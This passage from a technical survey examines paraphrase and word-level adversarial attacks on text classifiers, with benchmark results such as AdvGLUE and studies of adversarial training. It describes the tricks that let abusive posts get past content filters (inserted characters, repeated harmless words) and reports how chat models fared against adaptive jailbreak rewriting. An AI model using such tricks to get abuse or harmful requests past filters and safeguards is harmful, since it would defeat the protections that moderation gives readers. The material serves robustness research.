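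Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28% in a different class. But participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11.2% of the reviews that nobody had altered. If they made mistakes at the same rate on the altered reviews, the share $v$ that really kept its label satisfies

$$0.719 = 0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1 - v)$$

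which gives a $v$ of about 78%. People probably made more mistakes on the altered reviews, which they rated as less clear (2.60 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 3.44 for the originals). Some of the remaining 22% may therefore be confusing text rather than text with the opposite sentiment.

Across the nine attacks, participants gave the original label to between 87.5% of the examples, for the best attack, and 55.4%, for the worst two, BAE and CLARE. The lower figure is barely better than guessing. BAE had kept 82% of its labels in Mozes and colleagues' study, which used much longer reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues limited their reviews to 50 words. They also sampled evenly across different amounts of alteration, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts made up more of the sample than they would in an ordinary attack.

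Participants also saw some altered reviews next to the originals and rated how well the meaning had survived. The average was 2.11 out of 4, where 2 means "somehow". One attack kept the label 86.8% of the time but scored only 2.09 for meaning. The same attack can therefore look much worse in a study that measures meaning than in one that measures labels.

The 72% figure for the nine attacks falls within the range for paraphrase attacks, but the protocols differ too much to rank the two kinds of attack. Morris and colleagues assumed in 2020 that paraphrases preserve meaning "by definition". That is true of the word, but the figures in the opening table show that paraphrasing programs often change the meaning.

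Stricter automatic limits can help word-level attacks preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on TextFooler, an attack that had turned praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They chose new cut-offs based on human ratings, raising the required similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9 and between whole sentences to 0.98. The average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18, but most of the attack's successes disappeared.

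Removing the word cut-off raised the tightened attack's success rate on five datasets from 5–15% to 53–87%, while removing the sentence cut-off raised it only to 23–45%. A paraphrase attack can't use a word cut-off, because its rewrites have no one-to-one match between old words and new ones. It has to rely on comparing whole sentences, which is the weaker check.

### Why a similarity score misses a "not"

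An automatic check usually turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and measures the angle between the two vectors. The score, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simplified encoder shows the problem. Suppose it adds up one vector per word, and the word vectors all have the same length and point in unrelated directions. If a rewrite drops $k$ of a sentence's $n$ words, the similarity is

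$$\cos = \sqrt{1 - \frac{k}{n}}$$

Deleting one word from a twenty-word sentence gives a similarity of 0.97, whether the word is "not" or "very". Deleting a five-word clause gives 0.87. In this simplified model, the minimum similarity of 0.7 required by Iyyer and colleagues would allow an attack to delete half the words, and the 0.8 required by Roth and colleagues would allow it to delete a third. Even the 0.98 cut-off would allow an attack to delete "not" from a sentence of 26 words or more.

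Real encoders use context, so "not" can change how they represent nearby words. The change can still be tiny, as with the negated sentence about research grants that scored 0.98.

Word substitution has the same problem. "Good" and "bad" appear in the same places in sentences, so a model that learns from context represents them similarly. One word-level attack that uses BERT to suggest substitutes therefore also needs a dictionary to remove antonyms.

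Encoder scores are less reliable for this purpose than published tests suggest. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, has a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, and a version of BERT trained for the task has 0.87. Those pairs range from unrelated to equivalent, so much of the correlation comes from telling different topics apart. An adversarial example and its original are nearly always about the same topic, so the check has to make much finer distinctions among pairs with high scores.

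An attack searches for rewrites that get past its checks, so the flaws in a check matter more than its average accuracy. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the checks directly to measure how easily they fail. Ranganath and Ramesh's trained paraphraser in effect attacked its similarity check, keeping that score high while its two-way entailment score fell sharply.

Entailment models handle negation better because they are trained on pairs labelled as contradictions, and testing entailment in both directions, as Kassem and Saad do, can also catch missing clauses. Grammar checkers cannot replace human judges either. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, one popular checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while participants who compared the reviews with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%.

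### Does the attacker have to write well?

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack on a system with human readers must produce text that keeps its label and looks natural. Their participants suspected a computer had altered 21.4% of the original reviews and 60.3% of the adversarial ones, so by this standard most of the adversarial reviews are not a threat.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) take the opposite side in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that someone who posts abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood, and doesn't care whether it looks tampered with. They put fooling the classifier, keeping the malicious content and using few queries ahead of small changes and good grammar.

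The ROCKET attack combines tricks that people use on social media. It inserts spaces or stray characters into words, swaps letters, and adds harmless words. For abusive posts, it adds 180 copies of "peace" at the end. It needs only the filter's decision to accept or block a post. On one set of hateful tweets it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries on average, but it almost never got past two spam filters.

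Three judges then compared 100 rewrites per attack with the originals and scored how much of the abuse survived, from 0 (none) to 2 (all of it). ROCKET, which produces ugly text, scored 1.98. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack, which replace words with near-synonyms and are designed to be unnoticeable, scored 0.87, 0.94 and 0.35. Replacing an insult with a rare synonym often leaves a sentence that is no longer insulting.

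Under this argument, bad grammar and obvious tampering are acceptable when the reader doesn't mind them. Losing the label is still unacceptable, because Chen and colleagues consider keeping the malicious content as important as fooling the classifier. The argument therefore can't be used to defend the paraphrase attacks in the opening table.

The argument is also weaker when the text has to persuade someone. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives the examples of fake reviews, which must convince shoppers, and phishing emails, whose recipients have learned to look for clumsy writing. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni and colleagues add that suspicion is a matter of degree. A reader might take "gaced" for an ordinary typo of "graced", but would be more suspicious of a review that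 mentions "usa childish comedies". They leave StyleAdv out of their study partly because a product review in biblical style would look out of place.

Chen and colleagues also considered paraphrase attacks unrealistic because they need a paraphrasing model. That was reasonable in 2022, but anyone with a chatbot now has a model that writes fluently with no effort from the attacker. Fluency no longer separates good attacks from bad ones, so the harder test is whether the content survives. Sultana and colleagues' system turned a sexist tweet into a polite one that few readers would suspect. By Chen and colleagues' standard, that attack failed because the abuse did not reach readers.

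## Are large pretrained models still fooled?

Most of the attacks described so far targeted an LSTM or a relative of BERT, which are tiny by today's standards. If stronger models resist paraphrase attacks, a developer may be able to fix the problem by switching models. Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) provides the longest record of results across models, because researchers have kept testing new ones on it since Wang and colleagues released it in 2021.

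### The models of 2021

AdvGLUE's main test set has 4,978 altered examples. About half (2,546) contain word-level changes, including typos. Another 1,013 contain added distractions, such as a random web address or the phrase "and true is true", and 747 come from tests that people wrote. Only 672, about one in seven, are in the "syntactic" group, which contains rewritten sentences.

Three methods produced that group, one of which is SCPN. Another, T3, adjusts a network's internal representation of a sentence until the sentence it generates fools the victim model. The third applies hand-written rules, and hardly any of its output fooled a model. If each method's share of the group matches its success rate after filtering, SCPN produced about half of the group, or about 6% of the benchmark.

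The table gives accuracy in percent. The word-level column averages five kinds of change.

| Model | GLUE | All of AdvGLUE | Word-level changes | Syntactic rewrites | Distracting additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 44.9 | 24.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 42.2 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 49.1 |
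| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 67.2 | 57.4 | 47.2 |

Every model scored more than 30 points lower on AdvGLUE than on ordinary GLUE. Random guessing would score about 47% on average, since four of the five tasks have two labels and MNLI has three. ELECTRA, a later relative of BERT, had the best score on GLUE and the second-worst on AdvGLUE, so accuracy on normal text was a poor guide to robustness.

All six models did better on the syntactic rewrites than on the distracting additions or most of the human-written tests. On ANLI, a set of entailment pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, none scored above 27%. There were exceptions, such as T5's 69.0% on a set of hand-made tests about negation and the order of events, compared with 50.5% on the rewrites.

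BERT did better on the rewrites than on the word-level changes, but the other five models did worse, by 12 points for T5 and 10 for DeBERTa. Better pretraining seems to have helped more with altered words than with restructured sentences.

### Which benchmarks contain paraphrases

Wang and colleagues kept the main test set hidden, and developers must upload a model to have it scored. That rules out most commercial chatbots, so later studies use the 576 examples in the published development set. Newer benchmarks for chat models mostly leave out paraphrasing.

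| Benchmark | What it alters | Does it paraphrase the input? |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE (2021) | The text to be classified | Yes, in about one example in seven |
| AdvGLUE++ (2023) | The text to be classified | No, it uses five word-level attacks |
| PromptBench (2023) | The instruction to the model | No, it rewords only the instruction |
| Restyled reviews (2023) | The text to be classified | Yes, without searching for versions that fool the model |

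*DecodingTrust* tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the original AdvGLUE and introduces AdvGLUE++, a set of 38,054 examples aimed at chat models rather than BERT. The examples come from word-level attacks on three small open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna.

PromptBench's "semantic-level" attack rewords the instruction, such as a request to label a sentence's sentiment, and leaves the sentence itself unchanged. It tests whether a developer's choice of wording affects the answer. Its results are weak evidence about spammers, who control the message but not the filter's instructions.

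### Chat models on the public examples

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT shortly after its release, with a prompt for each task and no further training. The paper's "attack success rates" are ordinary error rates, since it lists random guessing at 50% on the two-label tasks. On that reading, ChatGPT's accuracy on the 576 examples was about 70%, averaged over the five tasks. The best earlier model, a version of GPT-3, got about 58%, and most of the others did no better than guessing.

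Deniz and colleagues ran the same examples on newer models. Their tables list "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5", "Gemini 3" and "Grok 4", but the model identifiers in their appendix show that they tested the smaller, cheaper versions: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. They used the same versions on reviews restyled as Bible verses, so GPT-5 may have failed to beat GPT-4 on those reviews partly because a small model was being compared with a large one.

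The last row below shows human agreement for comparison. After filtering the automatic examples, Wang and colleagues measured how often one randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority of five. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 75.3 | 65.5 | 82.0 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 50.4 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 71.1 |
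| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.6 | 53.7 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 68.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.3 | 73.6 | 90.1 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.1 | 65.3 | 96.3 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.1 | 86.8 | 90.1 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| One human annotator | 87 | 89 | 92 | 85 | 89 | 88 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a small model from late 2025, scores within about three points of a single human annotator. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority, and they exclude the distracting and human-written examples. Even so, the benchmark leaves little room to measure improvement, and much stronger models have appeared since.

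Progress was uneven. GPT-4o scored 17 points lower than the original ChatGPT on MNLI, a gap too large to attribute easily to chance. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap, since wording can change how often a model answers "maybe", one of MNLI's three options. Gaps of a few points on a single task could be chance. QQP, for example, has only 78 examples and a margin of error of about nine points.

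None of these scores measures accuracy on paraphrases alone. If the public examples have the same mix as the hidden ones, about 80 of the 576 are syntactic rewrites, and SCPN generated about half of those. A model that got every SCPN paraphrase wrong and everything else right would still score about 93%.

### Low scores that may come from bad labels

The same models do much worse on AdvGLUE++. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, GPT-5 mini 64.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 68.9%, averaged over the five tasks. Attacks aimed at chat models may be more powerful, but the results on RTE, the small entailment dataset, suggest another explanation for the lower scores.

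RTE has two labels. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each got 90.1% of the RTE examples right on AdvGLUE, where people had checked the labels, but only 52.8% on AdvGLUE++. Suppose a model is right on 90.1% of the pairs whose correct answer survived the attack. When the attack has reversed the correct answer, the model should match the outdated label only 9.9% of the time. If $v$ is the share of examples that kept their label, then

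$$0.528 = 0.901\,v + 0.099\,(1 - v)$$

which gives a $v$ of about 53%. That is close to the validity of AESOP's paraphrases on the same dataset. The calculation assumes that the surviving pairs are no harder than AdvGLUE's, which may be wrong. Human labels on a few hundred AdvGLUE++ pairs would show whether the models or the labels are at fault.

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used AdvGLUE++ to test whether compressing a model makes it easier to fool. They shrank Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models by replacing large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones, then measured how much accuracy dropped from the original GLUE text to the altered text. Compression often made the drop smaller. Larger models and chat-tuned models generally had bigger drops than smaller and untuned ones.

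These results don't show that the compressed models classify altered text better. If compression cuts accuracy on clean text from 90% to 70% and leaves accuracy on altered text at 50%, the fall shrinks from 40 points to 20 without any improvement in the model. The chat models' larger falls may likewise occur because they do better on clean text and so have more accuracy to lose. Asante and colleagues suggest that chat models are more vulnerable because they follow instructions, including an attacker's, but word swaps in a film review don't give any instructions.

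### Restyled sentences

The best evidence on how sentence rewriting affects recent models comes from *DecodingTrust*, which used STRAP to rewrite SST-2 reviews in four styles, with a light and a heavy version of each. Deniz and colleagues also tested two milder changes to the same reviews, one adding misspellings and extra spaces and the other replacing single words with Shakespearean ones. The table averages their published scores, in percent, separately for the two word-level versions and the eight restyled ones.

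| Model | Word-level changes | Restyled sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 85.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.4 | 88.5 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 94.4 | 88.8 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3 | 90.4 | 5.9 |

Newer models do better on restyled sentences, so some of the older models' errors were real mistakes. But the gap between the original and restyled columns barely changes. If restyling exposed a weakness that better models lack, the gap should shrink as accuracy rises. We would expect a steady gap if the same spoiled sentences lowered every model's accuracy by about five points.

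One example from Deniz and colleagues (2025) supports this. The original review praises a film as "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The heavily restyled Shakespearean version calls it "a soberly sad look on young women", which reads more like a complaint, but the test still counts only "positive" as correct. A poetic version of the same review ends with "the film's young ladies' view" and gives no verdict.

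### When a model scores zero

Some scores are too low to be explained by adversarial examples. In the 2025 results, a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 0% on both SST-2 and RTE, although random guessing would get about half of their combined 229 two-label examples right.

In the 2026 paper, Deniz and colleagues attribute such collapses to distillation, the training of a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. They argue that distillation usually has a second stage, in which the student learns from corrections to its own attempts, and that DeepSeek's method omits it. In their account, this makes the student overconfident, and small changes to the input are enough to alter its answer. As evidence, they compared the distilled models' internal representations of 50 altered SST-2 reviews with those of the original models. The average similarity was below 0.1, where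 1 means identical direction. With a distillation method that includes the second stage, it was 0.83 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen.

This shows that the distilled models process the prompts differently, but not that the altered wording fooled them. The model must answer with exactly one word, "positive" or "negative", and a program extracts the label from the reply. A model trained to write long chains of reasoning may give replies that the program can't read, which all count as errors. Its accuracy on the unaltered reviews would tell the two explanations apart, since a formatting problem would lower that score too.

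### What a fixed benchmark cannot show

AdvGLUE is a record of what fooled three particular models, one of them a BERT, in 2021. By construction, those three would score zero on its word-level and syntactic parts. But the BERT in the first table, which Wang and colleagues trained from a different random seed, classified 44.9% of the syntactic rewrites correctly. That is only about as good as guessing, but it means that nearly half of the attack's successes failed against a retrained model of the same kind.

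Examples that fooled BERT should lose more of their effect on a model with a different design and far more training data. A high score on AdvGLUE therefore shows that a new model doesn't share BERT's mistakes, but the model may make others that nobody has looked for.

Models may also do better on the public examples because they saw them in training. The examples have been online since 2021, and the GLUE sentences they are based on for longer. A model trained on a sentence and its label has an advantage on any paraphrase of that sentence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found signs that classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content had seen public prompts in training. The most accurate of the ten classifiers tested got 91.0% of public benchmark prompts right and 33.8% of new ones. The new prompts may also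 have been harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole gap.

The larger problem is that with a fixed set, the attacker gets only one try per example, chosen before the new model existed. GPT-5 mini misclassified 11.5% of the restyled reviews on average, and 17.1% of the worst set, the reviews heavily restyled as Bible verses. But each review has eight restyled versions, and an attacker who can submit all eight succeeds if the model misclassifies any one of them.

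The share of reviews with at least one misclassified version lies between 17% and 92%. It would be 17% if every error fell on a review that was also misclassified in the Bible style, 63% if errors were independent across styles, and 92% if no review was misclassified in more than one style. The published averages don't show which figure is closest to the true share, and many of the misclassifications would come from rewrites that spoiled the sentence rather than from real mistakes by the model. Still, the same model on the same texts could have an average error rate of 11.5% and an attack success rate several times as high.

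Deniz and colleagues compared fixed attacks with an adaptive one, though on requests for harmful help rather than on classification. The fixed attacks were ready-made tricks that earlier researchers had collected. In the adaptive attack, called PAIR, a language model kept rewriting each request in response to the target's replies. The table gives the percentage of attempts that each model resisted.

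| Model | Ready-made tricks | Adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 20.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.8 | 75.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 |

The last four models look almost equally safe on the fixed test but differ by up to 76 points on the adaptive one. Adaptive rewriting doesn't always work, since Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only a few points. Stronger models show the same pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had almost fully neutralised fixed ways of disguising a request, and that most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive.

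Refusing a harmful request is a different task from labelling a review, so these figures don't predict how often a paraphrase search would fool the same models as classifiers. The closest evidence on classification is Sultana and colleagues' work on the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama 3. Again, adaptive rewriting did far better than fixed instructions, though some of its successes had probably changed the correct label. A comparable test of today's models would need a new search against each model, with the same limit on candidate rewrites, and people to label the successful rewrites.

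## Does training on paraphrases protect against other attacks?

A developer whose classifier fails on paraphrases can paraphrase the training texts, label each paraphrase the same as its original, and retrain on both. Strictly defined, adversarial training adds only rewrites that fool the model, but many studies add every paraphrase they generate. If the retrained model makes fewer mistakes under attack, the result could support any of three claims.

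| Claim | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists the same generator | SCPN's paraphrases of the training texts | SCPN's paraphrases of new texts |
| The model resists other paraphrasers | SCPN's paraphrases | Paraphrases from a translation system, a style transfer system or a language model |
| The model resists other kinds of attack | SCPN's paraphrases | Word swaps, typos or distracting sentences |

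All three experiments need a fresh attack on the retrained model and an ordinary model attacked in the same way for comparison. Reusing the examples that fooled the old model would overstate the new model's robustness, since even an ordinary BERT trained from a different random seed avoids some of the original's mistakes.

### The same generator in training and testing

Iyyer and colleagues retrained their LSTM classifiers on paraphrases of the SST and SICK training sets, then attacked them again. They used the same templates to generate the training paraphrases and the attacks.

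| Dataset | Paraphraser | Examples broken | Accuracy on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 41.8% → 31.4% | 83.1% → 83.0% |
| SST | Round-trip translation | 20.2% → 20.0% | 83.1% → 82.3% |
| SICK | SCPN | 33.8% → 19.8% | 82.1% → 82.7% |
| SICK | Round-trip translation | 20.4% → 11.2% | 82.1% → 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's paraphrases helped on both SST and SICK without reducing accuracy. Training on round-trip translations helped only on SICK. Iyyer and colleagues say the translations didn't help on SST because they lacked syntactic variety. SICK's sentences are short and plain, so they can be reworded in fewer ways, and the training translations probably covered more of the rewordings used in the attack.

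They also warn that the experiment shows resistance only to the templates SCPN used. In each row of the table, the classifier is tested against the paraphraser it trained on. They don't report how the SCPN-trained classifier handled round-trip translations, or the reverse, so the table supports only the first claim.

Even that protection weakens if the attacker can try more rewrites. With ten rewrites, the attack breaks 41.8% of examples before retraining and 31.4% after it. If tries were independent, each rewrite would have a 5.3% chance of success before retraining and a 3.7% chance after it, and fifty rewrites would break 93% and 85% of examples. Real tries are not independent, so both fifty-rewrite estimates are probably too high, but retraining that stops a quarter of the successes with ten rewrites may stop a much smaller share with fifty.

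Retraining worked better against search-and-replace rules. Ribeiro and colleagues took the 4 rules for visual questions and 16 for sentiment that at least 20 of their 26 experts accepted, applied them to the training data and retrained the models. The rules turned 12.6% of correct predictions into errors on each task before retraining, but only 1.4% on the visual task and 3.4% on sentiment afterwards. The error rate on ordinary validation data rose from 44.4% to 45.7% on the visual task and fell from 22.1% to 21.3% on sentiment. These changes are no larger than retraining from a different random seed would cause.

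The test sentences were new, but they were changed by the same rules as the training sentences. A model trained on "colour" no longer makes errors on that spelling, but it may still make errors on "grey". The large improvement makes sense because each rule always makes the same change, so the model has only a few changes to learn.

Studies of word-level attacks usually run the same kind of test. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, describes adding the attack's successful word swaps to the training data, with labels copied from the originals. According to *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), recent language-processing studies use adversarial training only to show that a model resists the attack it trained on.

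Knowing the attack in advance does not always help much. In a contest to detect machine-written text, described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the teams had the code for the attacks. Many attacks that work on unprepared detectors, such as extra spaces and deleted articles, became easy to handle, but detectors still scored only 60.6% on paraphrased texts and 61.3% on texts with synonym swaps. The organisers suggest that simple preprocessing can't undo a paraphrase, so a detector has to learn what paraphrased machine text looks like, and it is often quite different from ordinary machine text.

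### A different paraphraser

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues, 2019) tested whether protection against one paraphraser carries over to another. For each request about the weather or alarms, the model picks one of 11 intents, such as changing an alarm, and marks details such as the place and time. An answer counts as correct only if the intent and all the details are right.

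They built four test sets, each with a different paraphraser. Two used Facebook's translation system to translate sentences into Spanish or Czech and back. The third used another translation system, also through Czech. The fourth used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence and reconstructs it, with noise added to the compressed version. They kept only paraphrases that changed the intent predicted by the ordinary model. Two people then labelled each one from scratch, and a third settled disagreements. Paraphrases that made no sense were dropped.

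The extra training data came from Facebook's system. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Ordinary requests | Spanish, same system | Czech, same system | Czech, other system | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 87.1 | 21.4 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 32.8 |
| No paraphrases, five models combined | 88.2 | 23.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Spanish round trips | 86.8 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
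| Czech round trips | 86.8 | 32.0 | 50.7 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| Both | 86.4 | 40.8 | 47.4 | 37.1 | 36.0 |

When the language and the translation system matched those used in training, accuracy rose by 20 points for Spanish and 17 for Czech. Changing the language cut the gain to between 7 and 11 points. Keeping Czech but changing the translation system cut the gain to 9 points, so the system mattered about as much as the language.

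Against the autoencoder, the gain was only 4 or 5 points, and part of it comes from how the test sets were built. They contain sentences that were difficult for the ordinary model, so almost any other model should do better on them. Combining five ordinary models, none trained on paraphrases, gained 2.6 points on the autoencoder's sentences. That leaves only a point or two attributable to training on round-trip translations.

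The researchers chose these sentences because the ordinary model had changed its answer, yet its new answer was correct for between a fifth and a third of them. The model was rarely wrong about the original request, so most of the paraphrases it got right must have changed what the user was asking for. "Cancel the alarm" and "Pause the alarm", for example, may look like paraphrases, but they belong to different intents.

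Combining the two languages helped little. Average accuracy over the four test sets was 40.3%, compared with about 39% for either language alone, and the model trained on both did slightly worse on each language than the model trained only on that one.

Einolghozati and colleagues also tried a consistency loss, which penalises the model for scoring a sentence and its paraphrase differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2$$

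Here $z(x)$ is the list of raw scores the model gives to the possible labels for a sentence $x$, $x'$ is a paraphrase of it, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes disagreement. With Spanish paraphrases, the loss raised accuracy on the Spanish test set from 21.4% to 45.3%, more than adding the paraphrases as training data did. It helped less against most other paraphrasers. For example, accuracy rose only 1.3 points on Czech round trips from the same system and fell 1.1 points on the autoencoder's sentences. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by 2.4 points.

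Huang and Chang's result is more encouraging, since SCPN broke fewer examples after they trained classifiers on SynPG's paraphrases. But the two generators are similar, because both rewrite sentences to fit a requested parse.

Some studies measure consistency instead of accuracy. *RoParQ* (2025) measured how much accuracy varies between versions of exam questions, and found that fine-tuning small language models on paraphrased questions made them as consistent as much larger ones. A model that gets 40% right on every version would look perfectly consistent, so this measure means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

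### From paraphrases to typos and word swaps

The most thorough test of the third claim uses models that score texts instead of classifying them. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained search models, which score how relevant a passage is to a query, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Most attacks on a reward model edited a worse answer until it outscored the better one. The inserted-sentence attack instead added an unrelated sentence to the better answer, and succeeded if that answer's score rose at all.

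In paraphrase training, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, paraphrased each text, and a consistency loss pushed the model being trained to give both versions similar scores. Other models trained on texts with typos and shuffled words, or on texts with an unrelated sentence inserted. The editing attacks ran for up to 512 rounds, with 256 candidates in each round.

The table shows results for the reward models, which are built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each cell gives the attack success rate. For editing attacks, the average number of edits needed follows in brackets, with failed attacks counted as 512 edits.

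| Extra training | Typos and shuffled words | Word-piece swaps chosen with the model's parameters | Natural word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.3% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.2% |
| Typos and shuffled words | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.8% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
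| Several methods, without paraphrases | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Paraphrase training hardly changed the success rates, although attackers needed 26–31% more edits. Training on inserted sentences helped more against typos and word swaps. Paraphrase training helped search models even less, and the models that reorder search results became slightly easier to fool with typos, which succeeded after an average of 114 edits instead of 122. Tamber and colleagues left paraphrases out of their combined method because of these weak results.

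The experiment did not include paraphrase attacks on any of the models, so we don't know whether the training protected them against paraphrases alone or had little effect at all. If the consistency loss was too weak to have much effect, the experiment can't show whether protection against paraphrases carries over to other attacks.

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, attacked classifiers with both paraphrases and word swaps. They trained five language models to label the sentiment of Bangla texts as positive, negative or neutral, using four datasets. They then retrained each model on successful paraphrases, on translations into English and back, or on examples from all their attack families. The comparison attacks from outside the study were TextFooler and BAE, which swap words. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the models and datasets.

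| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on round trips | Trained on all attack families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Round trip | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training on one attack also reduces the success of others. The table can't show this because it has no column for models without adversarial training. They acknowledge the gap and say that a matched test of those models is under way. Attack success rates also differ little between the columns, and the paraphrase attack succeeded more often against models trained on paraphrases than against models trained on round-trip translations. That is odd if training teaches resistance to a particular attack, but with only one random seed it may be chance.

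The same paper includes a smaller test of one ordinary BanglaBERT model. The paraphrase attack succeeded on 12.8% of examples from one dataset and 13.4% from another. For the retrained BanglaBERT models, the average over all four datasets was 16.3%. Because these results cover different sets of texts, they don't show whether retraining helped or did harm.

Attack success differed more clearly between models than between kinds of training data. BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% against BanglishBERT, averaged over the three kinds of training. No human judges checked the rewrites, and Ahmed and colleagues point out one successful paraphrase that changed the meaning.

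*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that trained a language model on paraphrased instructions, then tested it on instructions altered with typos, word substitutions, random strings and paraphrases in several languages. Average accuracy was 2.5% higher than with ordinary training on instructions. The gain is small, and as with PromptBench, the test altered the instruction, not the text that an attacker would control.

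These studies give little reason to expect a paraphrase-trained classifier to resist word swaps. The most careful one found almost no effect, and none compared a classifier before and after paraphrase training under both kinds of attack.

### From embedding changes to paraphrases

Many defences don't use rewritten text. Before a language model processes a sentence, it turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can shift these numbers slightly, in whatever direction most increases the model's error, and train the model to keep its answer. This method comes from work on image classifiers.

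Wang and colleagues tested three robust training methods on AdvGLUE. FreeLB trains on shifted embeddings. SMART penalises the model when a small shift changes its prediction. InfoBERT discourages the model from keeping details of the input that don't help it predict the label. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the word-level column is an average over five kinds of change.

| Model | Word-level changes | Syntactic rewrites | Distracting additions |
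|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 56.0 | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 62.0 | 55.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 52.3 | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 55.4 | 44.6 | 31.5 |
| BERT | 39.8 | 44.9 | 24.2 |
| BERT with SMART | 39.0 | 40.7 | 16.6 |

On syntactic rewrites, SMART gained about five points with RoBERTa and lost four with BERT. FreeLB made no difference, and InfoBERT lost six points. Two of the five tasks have fewer than 50 syntactic examples each, so the margin of error on these averages is about five points, and SMART's gain could be due to chance. No method helped with distracting additions.

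Training with small shifts in embeddings probably protects against small changes to the text. Replacing "film" with "movie" moves one embedding a short way, whereas moving a clause to the front changes the word at almost every position. A model can be stable against the first change and still fail on the second. But even on word-level changes, only SMART with RoBERTa showed a gain.

A more direct test would train a classifier on word swaps and attack it with a paraphraser. *TextShield* (2023), which describes a defence against word-level attacks, cites two earlier papers for the view that the best defences against one kind of attack fail against another. Its own experiments test detectors of altered text, all of which did worse on sentence-level attacks than on word-level ones.

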